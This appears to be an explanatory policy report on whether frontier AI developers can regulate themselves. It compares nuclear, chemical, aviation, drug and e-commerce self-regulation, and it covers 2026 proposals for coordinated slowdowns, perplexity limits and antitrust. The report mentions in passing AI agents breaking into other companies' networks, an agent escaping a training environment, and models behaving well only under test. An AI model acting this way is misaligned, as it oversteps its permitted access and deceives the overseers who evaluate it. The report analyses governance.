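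Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, and those that signed in September scored 45 percent. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap exists because more careful companies signed earlier, and it isn't evidence that signing makes companies careful.

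New laws also make it harder to tell how much the voluntary promises achieved. Several developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached, and some of that work may owe more to the deadlines than to the promises made in Seoul. But a legal duty does not guarantee good work either, as xAI's bare-bones framework in California shows, so a fair comparison between voluntary promises and laws would not assume perfect compliance with the laws.

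Incident counts are no better as a measure, because they depend on how many incidents a developer detects and reports. Suppose two developers each have ten break-ins. One monitors its agents well and detects and reports four, while the other detects and reports one. The more careful developer looks four times as dangerous. Anthropic's four disclosures and Google's three companies are therefore weak evidence of which developer is safer, and a developer that reports nothing may not be looking for incidents.

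A fairer comparison is becoming possible. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026, and Illinois will require audits. Researchers could test whether each company keeps the promises that are now backed by law better than it keeps its other promises.

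## Has self-regulation worked in other hazardous industries?

Frontier AI developers have regulated themselves for only a few years, which is too short to learn much about rare disasters. Nuclear operators and chemical companies have done so for decades, with very different results. Other industries show what can happen when a government delegates safety work to a manufacturer, regulates strictly, or mostly doesn't intervene.

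### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the public reaction helped stop utilities from ordering new reactors for about thirty years. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant has joined.

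In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time it worked like this:

1. About 20 inspectors examined each site every two years. Some worked for INPO permanently, and others were on loan from utilities other than the one under inspection.
2. INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s.
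3. Once a year, INPO's president revealed all the grades to the heads of the 26 utilities in a private room. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
4. The industry's mutual insurer looked at the grades and charged well-run plants less. A utility that left INPO risked losing its insurance.

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, described the nuclear utilities' self-regulation after the Three Mile Island accident as a surprising success. The title refers to the risk that another meltdown at the worst-run plant would ruin them all. But peer pressure alone was not enough. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), Rees saw the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a utility if its peers failed to persuade it.

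Self-regulation at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania needed the backing of a government regulator. The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), supplied much of the expertise, but only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close the plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several executives lost their jobs in 1988.

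Nuclear plants became safer. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold drop in radiation accident rates since the 1980s. Safety also had financial benefits, since an emergency shutdown costs a plant roughly $10 million, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 1998 that INPO's work had helped plants run at full output more of the time.

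It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the utilities joined at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident. The two layers of oversight could also fail together. In 2002, workers at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant found that corrosion had made a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel. NRC inspectors had prepared an order the previous fall to shut the plant for inspection, but senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*.

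The utilities did not create INPO until one of them had a meltdown, which matters for anyone who hopes AI developers will organize something similar. They already had a financial stake in each other's safety because, as Trout points out, the law had required every nuclear operator since 1975 to help pay for a major accident at any plant.

INPO's model now faces a harder test. In April 2026, nine companies were taking part in a government program to start up new kinds of reactor, but Camacho found only one of them in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Some of the companies said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections of existing plants, partly because its chair considered the industry's safety culture strong.

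### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The program included over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

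King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Members of the program were larger, better known and more polluting than other companies, and they cleaned up more slowly.

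The slower cleanup was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this check had little data to draw on. Their results are therefore better evidence that the program did not help than that it did harm. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half in the same years, so anyone looking only at members' progress could easily have credited Responsible Care.

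A company with stubborn pollution problems might join the program to get advice, and would then clean up slowly whether or not the program worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, pressure over a plant in New Jersey could make membership more attractive to Dow Chemical without directly changing emissions at its plant in Louisiana. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Emissions were falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase canceled out more than three years of progress.

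The size of the increase is uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect on pollution per employee, and they found increases of 7 to 9 percent in toxic air pollution only under some assumptions. They did not find the program's promised reduction in either version.

The same economists found much better results for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar nonmembers, they estimated that it prevented 0.66 a year per 100 plants, which would be a reduction of about 15 percent from the same starting rate.

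The difference between pollution and accidents makes sense if companies mainly protect themselves. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and appears on the news. Slow emissions mostly harm the neighbors, who may never trace an illness to its source. By this logic, AI developers would fix agents that break into other companies' networks sooner than they would reduce a small chance of catastrophe.

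From 2005, members had to get an independent audit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that this had no detectable effect on average emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. The certifiers assessed companies' management systems, not whether emissions were low enough. The White House Accord's audits have the same limitation.

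Responsible Care did help shareholders. Before the program existed, an accident at one chemical company led investors to sell shares in others. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that this effect shrank once the program began. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King worries that regulators may trust such programs more than they should. A program that calms the public without making companies safer can be worse than no program, because it reduces pressure for a law.

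### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let engineers who work for aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it could not easily hire enough specialists to do everything itself. The Deepwater Horizon commission praised the arrangement as an example of government and industry sharing experts, and noted that major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to 4 or 5 by 1991, even though there were at least ten times as many flights.

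By the time of that praise, the FAA had given Boeing more control over the engineers. The agency used to appoint them and they reported to it, but from 2009 Boeing chose them and managed their work.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, when it was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus. The plane had software that pushed its nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave false readings, pilots had to pull against the software to keep the nose up. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

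The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to such a fault within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test result but did not report it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of employees in that role said they perceived undue pressure.

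Concern for its reputation did not keep Boeing from cutting corners on the 737 MAX, even though plane crashes are about as visible as failures get and the two crashes cost the company more than $20 billion. The managers who cut corners were trying to catch up with a rival, and the losses came years later. The first crash also did not lead to a fix in time to prevent the second, which came less than five months later. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

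In 2020 Congress required the FAA to resume approving the individual company engineers who do certification work on its behalf, and made it illegal for companies to pressure them. Congress kept delegation, which had coexisted with improving safety for decades. This is a useful precedent for AI bills that rely on private assessors. A government can use a company's experts, but doing so is much riskier when the company chooses them and controls their promotions.

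### What the 1962 drug law cost

Before 1962, American drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

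The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic criticism of the 1962 law in 1973, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to 16. Peltzman used the growth of the drug market before 1962 to estimate that the number would have stayed around 40 without the law. If the law had mostly kept out useless drugs, the remaining ones should have been better on average, but he found little sign of that. He estimated that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines would have.

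Later researchers thought he blamed the law for too much. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had relied on a voluntary safety committee and had not required proof that drugs worked. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in America over the 1960s, so much of the American decline would probably have happened without the law. The remaining twofold difference is still a large loss.

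Peltzman probably also underestimated the benefits. The FDA reviewed drugs it had approved before 1962 and, by 1984, had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. The United States escaped most of the thalidomide disaster because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence. Under the older law, the company had to answer her because it could not sell the drug without applying to the FDA first.

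More recent evidence suggests that a regulator can work faster while keeping strict standards. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Opponents of AI regulation are right that delay kills people, but part of the remedy was a better-staffed regulator. Congress could likewise fund an AI evaluator well enough to finish its tests on time.

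The same delay may be worth more for frontier AI than for a drug, because frontier AI can harm people who never used it. A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it.

### How far regulation raised the cost of nuclear power

Nuclear power is the favorite example of people who think safety rules can stifle a technology. Crawford (2021) sets out their case in a review of a book by the engineer Jack Devanney. American regulators assume that even the smallest dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer, and they require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Under these two principles, no plant is ever safe enough. If a better design saves money, a regulator can decide that it is now reasonable to spend the savings on more protection.

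The form of the rules added to the cost. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987) criticized the NRC for mainly prescribing how to carry out each step instead of setting a standard and checking the result. Unpredictability may have hurt as much as strictness. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes the questions a utility would ask before investing $2 billion to $3 billion, such as whether events beyond the utility's control might delay a plant for years or double its cost.

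Poor management and falling productivity, as well as regulation, clearly raised the cost of building American nuclear plants. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in *Joule* in 2020 that indirect expenses such as supervising workers caused over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building had more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. Some of the supervision may itself have been a response to regulation, so this breakdown doesn't settle how much regulation contributed.

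If regulation kept nuclear plants from replacing coal, many people died as a result, because air pollution makes coal hundreds of times deadlier than nuclear power per unit of electricity. According to an online review of *Safe Enough?*, a history of nuclear regulation, early blunders increased public mistrust and led to excessive and chaotic rules, but better methods of estimating risk later made plants both safer and more efficient. AI companies that want to avoid the nuclear industry's fate therefore have a reason to accept moderate rules before an accident.

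AI has since become part of this argument. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) calls for the NRC to reassess the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues against loosening well-established protections, which it says regulators are being pressured to do by AI companies' claims that they urgently need electricity.

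Offshore drilling suggests that strict rules can also be worthwhile. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate among workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. Britain had required safety cases since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute resisted a similar requirement for years. The institute was the industry's main lobbyist and also wrote its safety standards, which industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". Differences in working conditions and record-keeping may explain some of the gap in deaths, but probably not all of it.

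### Online commerce after 1997

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, under which the private sector would lead and governments would avoid "undue restrictions" and keep any necessary laws simple and predictable. Adam Thierer and other supporters of permissionless innovation regard this as proof that light-touch regulation works.

Online shopping grew from less than 1 percent of American retail sales at the end of 1999 to about 16 percent in 2024, but existing law helped a great deal. Since the 1970s, for example, federal law had limited a cardholder's losses from credit card fraud to $50. Customers could therefore risk buying from a stranger, and banks had to find ways to stop fraud because they or the shops would pay for it.

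Light regulation was not essential for this growth, because online shopping took an even larger share of sales in Britain, under stricter European privacy law. Light regulation may have mattered more for new products. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that the European Union's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

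The framework failed to protect privacy. It asked companies to regulate themselves and warned that the government might step in if they did not. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission found that only 20 percent of a random sample of websites followed all four of its basic privacy principles at least in part. The commission asked Congress for a privacy law, but Congress did not pass one, and companies built large businesses on tracking their users. Lax security was also common. A break-in at Yahoo in 2013 exposed all three billion of its accounts.

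These were serious harms, but people could change their passwords and legislators could correct their mistakes years later. The 1997 approach suited a technology whose failures could mostly be fixed afterward.

### How frontier AI compares

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies | Online shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law behind the promises | Regulator could close a plant | No legal penalty for ignoring the program | Fraud laws, but only a weak threat on privacy |
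| Number of companies | 26 in 2011 | About 1,500, of which 160 or fewer joined | Many thousands |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Weak |
| Visible failures | Shutdowns and inspection results | Accidents, but not most pollution | Fraud, but not most misuse of data |
| Harm small enough to learn from | Yes at Three Mile Island, not guaranteed | No at Bhopal | Usually |

Self-regulation worked well for online shops even though there were many of them and they didn't share a reputation, because most of their failures were small and customers noticed them. It needed much more support in industries where a failure could be disastrous, such as nuclear power.

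Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies. The UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation* concludes that peer pressure works best in small, fairly uniform and closely connected industries, and five developers lead the field in America. But most utilities had a local monopoly, so they could lend their best engineers to a struggling neighbor without losing customers. An AI developer that did the same would be helping a competitor. Chinese developers and small companies that build on open-weight models would also remain outside any American self-regulatory group.

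AI developers face a real threat of legislation, but a weaker one than the nuclear utilities faced. Developers seem to take it seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Altman met congressional leaders in the week that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law. But the NRC could already close a plant when INPO began its inspections, whereas CAISI cannot stop a model. Preempting state laws would remove one of the threats that make self-regulation work, so people who want AI companies to regulate themselves well should be wary of it.

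AI developers only partly share a reputation. One company's accident can hurt the others by prompting rules for the whole industry, as members of Congress proposed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it can also send them customers. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that leading developers founded in 2023, as the beginnings of an AI counterpart to INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, but still a very long way from being one. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists independence and an exclusive focus on safety among the reasons INPO works.

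Break-ins come to light because victims can complain, but the public can't see when a model behaves well only under test or when a safety team loses an argument. Someone credible has to look inside the company. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI systems in use, finds that self-regulation without an independent certifier would block three of the verification methods it considers.

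Frontier AI is least suited to self-regulation because of the size of the harm it could cause. The break-ins of 2026 did little lasting damage and gave developers a warning, much as Three Mile Island warned the utilities. But nothing ensures that the next failure will be small. The Australian Treasury cites an official checklist that recommends considering self-regulation where there is no major concern about public health or safety and the consequences of its failure would be minor. Frontier AI meets neither condition. Nuclear power doesn't either, which is why INPO's inspectors have always worked alongside a regulator.

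## Can rival companies slow down together without a government rule?

American AI developers have no regulator like the nuclear industry's, but in 2026 the heads of several leading companies said they wanted to develop AI more slowly. If they can agree among themselves to slow down, and do so, a legal limit on speed is much less necessary.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures, many employees of frontier companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down. They did not ask any employer to slow down, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone.

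Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which all the players would gain from mutual restraint but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Talking doesn't help unless someone can punish cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives more reason for hope, because trust between the companies can sometimes be enough. Several chief executives have also now said publicly that they want to slow down.

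### Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He had two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He did not propose to stop training. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, if developers used it for safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

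1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
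3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favorably. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too, and that all three agreed within hours. But agreeing with an essay did not commit any of them to a date or a limit. Amodei himself wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

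Eleven weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to hold back models whose capabilities outrun their safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a later passage in which Amodei says that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Amodei has campaigned harder than any other executive for companies to slow down, but he evidently does not expect them to do enough voluntarily.

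He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first.

### Six weeks that buy two or three days

The second essay also announced that Anthropic had voluntarily put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. According to StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

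Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of what these measures would achieve. The estimates are highly uncertain.

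| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

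A six-week delay in pretraining can set Anthropic back by only a few days because its research continues. Its staff keep running experiments with existing models, and pretraining will use any better methods they find before it starts in January. The main loss is the new model's help with research. Suppose, for illustration, that this model would make research 6 percent faster than the current one does. Going without it for 42 days would then mean losing 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. Lifland thinks the real delay is slightly longer than the project's model suggests.

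A waiting period does more because it holds back AI's contribution to research every time a new model appears. Slower research delays the next model, so the wait for that model also starts later, and the delays compound. The total is still small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their result agrees with Lifland's figures but does not independently confirm them, since they use the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress.

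Thirty-seven days is about a tenth of one year, the minimum by Amodei's own standard of a year or two. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to an offer to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, Häggström changed the offered speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

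The estimates don't include some of the delay's intended benefits. If Anthropic's security in November was too weak to keep a spy from stealing the next model, waiting until January protects the public even if it doesn't slow research at all. Lifland also sees some value in practicing a waiting period before it matters more.

The small effect on research also means that Anthropic is giving up less than it seems to. Customers may get the next model six weeks late, which could cost the company revenue. But in the race toward AI that automates research, losing three days of progress shortens a company's lead by only about three days. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious sacrifice.

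OpenAI has also paused training. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to stop training its models for a time, and OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) early that month that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A pause that follows an accident lasts only until the company believes it has fixed the fault, and its rivals cannot know when that will be.

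### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's reply

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but that there should be limits, applying to everyone, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on a limit, and none would pass it without showing that its safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improved.

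Such a limit has to be a number that rival companies can compare. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one on November 22. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, its loss is

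L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. It is as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 5, so a limit would forbid going *below* a certain value.

One advantage of the measure is that it has kept falling steadily as models improved, while many other tests became too easy to be useful. It is also far more definite than most thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though competitors can now see more clearly where the company stands.

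On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded to OpenAI's proposal with Anthropic's own figures. He welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but found three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the details.

Perplexity does not reflect what a model learns by trial and error in reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on a general measure of capability that Kaplan uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

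Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that perplexity gets worse but the model doesn't. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones. A company might also spoil the comparison innocently, for example by adopting a new way of dividing text into tokens.

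Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore slow development while making it more dangerous.

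How much a limit would slow development is also uncertain. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight models with the same perplexity and found that they still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If the same is true of the leading closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress by less than that, because companies would put all their effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

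Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability when training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that AI's share of research work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as a model's performance. More measures would make cheating harder but give the companies more to argue about. A company that is strong in pretraining will prefer a limit on something else, and each of its rivals will likewise want to protect its own strength. Larsen and colleagues would accept even the simple version, because the companies could improve a flawed standard over time.

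### Checking compliance and dealing with a cheat

An agreed limit is of little use if nobody can check whether companies are keeping to it. Larsen and colleagues say that auditors would have to read a company's training code and data to catch a manipulated perplexity score, and might have to train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this work, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They would not have to share trade secrets with rivals, who mostly need to know whether the company is under the limit. But evaluators at one company cannot verify what the others are doing, and OpenAI's proposal does not name anyone to do the checking.

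It also doesn't specify what would happen to a company that broke the limit. The obvious penalty is that the other companies would stop observing it too. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that this threat might deter a company that expects its rivals to find out quickly. But carrying it out could be dangerous, because during the pause researchers would have kept finding better methods and the companies would have kept buying chips. Larsen and colleagues call this unused potential an "overhang".

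Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds in a year, while the computing power a company owns doubles every six months. After a year's pause, the company could start a training run with the equivalent of 12 times the computing power it had before (3 × 4). If one company defected, the honest ones could catch up quickly, which makes the threat believable. But then all of them would make a year's progress in a few months, with less time to test each step. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research into better pretraining methods. They still think a temporary limit is usually worth having, because the time it gains comes before the most dangerous models exist.

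Companies normally rely on contracts to hold each other to a bargain. If one developer broke the contract, another that had kept to it could sue for damages. But that lawsuit would fail if the contract was illegal, and an agreement to slow down may well be.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, regardless of the companies' reasons. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. A company can legally decide alone to delay a model, but if five companies agree to delay theirs, customers lose the better products that competition would have brought them, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel.

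Good intentions are a weak defense for an agreement between rivals under American antitrust law. An American engineers' association once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It held that antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, so an industry cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The main argument for slowing AI development together is also that competition makes it unsafe.

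Other kinds of cooperation are easier to defend, because companies that share a warning about a security flaw or test each other's models do not deprive customers of anything. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that the risk of an antitrust case may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. According to Just Security, developers' staff have often said in private that company lawyers stop them from working together more.

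In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission made the lawyers' job harder by withdrawing their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In 2026 they asked for comments on possible new ones. Meanwhile OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect competitors who copy their models by collecting the models' answers. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report that the companies were unsure how much antitrust law let them share. They went ahead anyway with a project that helps them commercially, so antitrust law is probably not the only thing holding back cooperation that would cost them money.

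The Accord's signatories promised to meet and update their safety standards, but Trump's signature does not give them immunity from antitrust suits. He could tell the Justice Department not to sue, but state attorneys general and customers still could, and customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, and held that the knowledge or approval of federal officials was no excuse.

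A company can try to avoid the problem by adopting a limit by itself and inviting others to do the same. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each developer would commit individually to the common limit. Parallel decisions are legal if each company really makes its own. But discussing the number, checking each other's compliance and threatening to respond to a breach are what would make a limit work, and the more the companies do these things, the more their decisions resemble an agreement.

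### Exemption or guidance

The companies have asked for an antitrust exemption so they can coordinate on safety. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", an attempt by the leading companies to keep competitors out. Some critics well to the administration's left are just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

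The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which is generally against regulation, takes the opposite view in *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. It wants the agencies to create a "safe harbor", a description of safety work that companies could do together without fear of a lawsuit. It argues that a safe harbor would reduce the need for heavy-handed rules, and that the agencies can word it narrowly enough to exclude cartels.

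In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prints their answers without names:

- Some wanted no change. One suggested that a standard-setting body could handle safety under existing law. Another thought the developers had already shown that they lack the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance.
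- The most common answer was that companies need guidance but no exemption. The Justice Department can issue a "business review letter", which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert who favored this wished for more confidence in today's agencies.
- One expert doubted that the agencies may weigh safety against competition at all after the engineers' case. This expert also preferred guidance, because officials can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.
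- At least one would accept an exemption, and thought that any explicit coordination needed either that or guidance.

Almost nobody wanted Congress to write a special antitrust exemption. But the experts who relied on guidance instead may have had modest cooperation in mind. A letter from the Justice Department could reassure companies that want to test models together. It cannot bind a court or stop customers from suing, so it would give little protection to companies that agreed to hold back products worth billions.

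### Cartel or safeguard

There is historical reason to suspect the companies. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls under what they had presented as joint research against smog. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. AI developers could profit from a slowdown in the same way. If five of them each cut research spending by $10 billion a year and kept their prices the same, together they would save $50 billion a year, even if the slowdown made no one safer.

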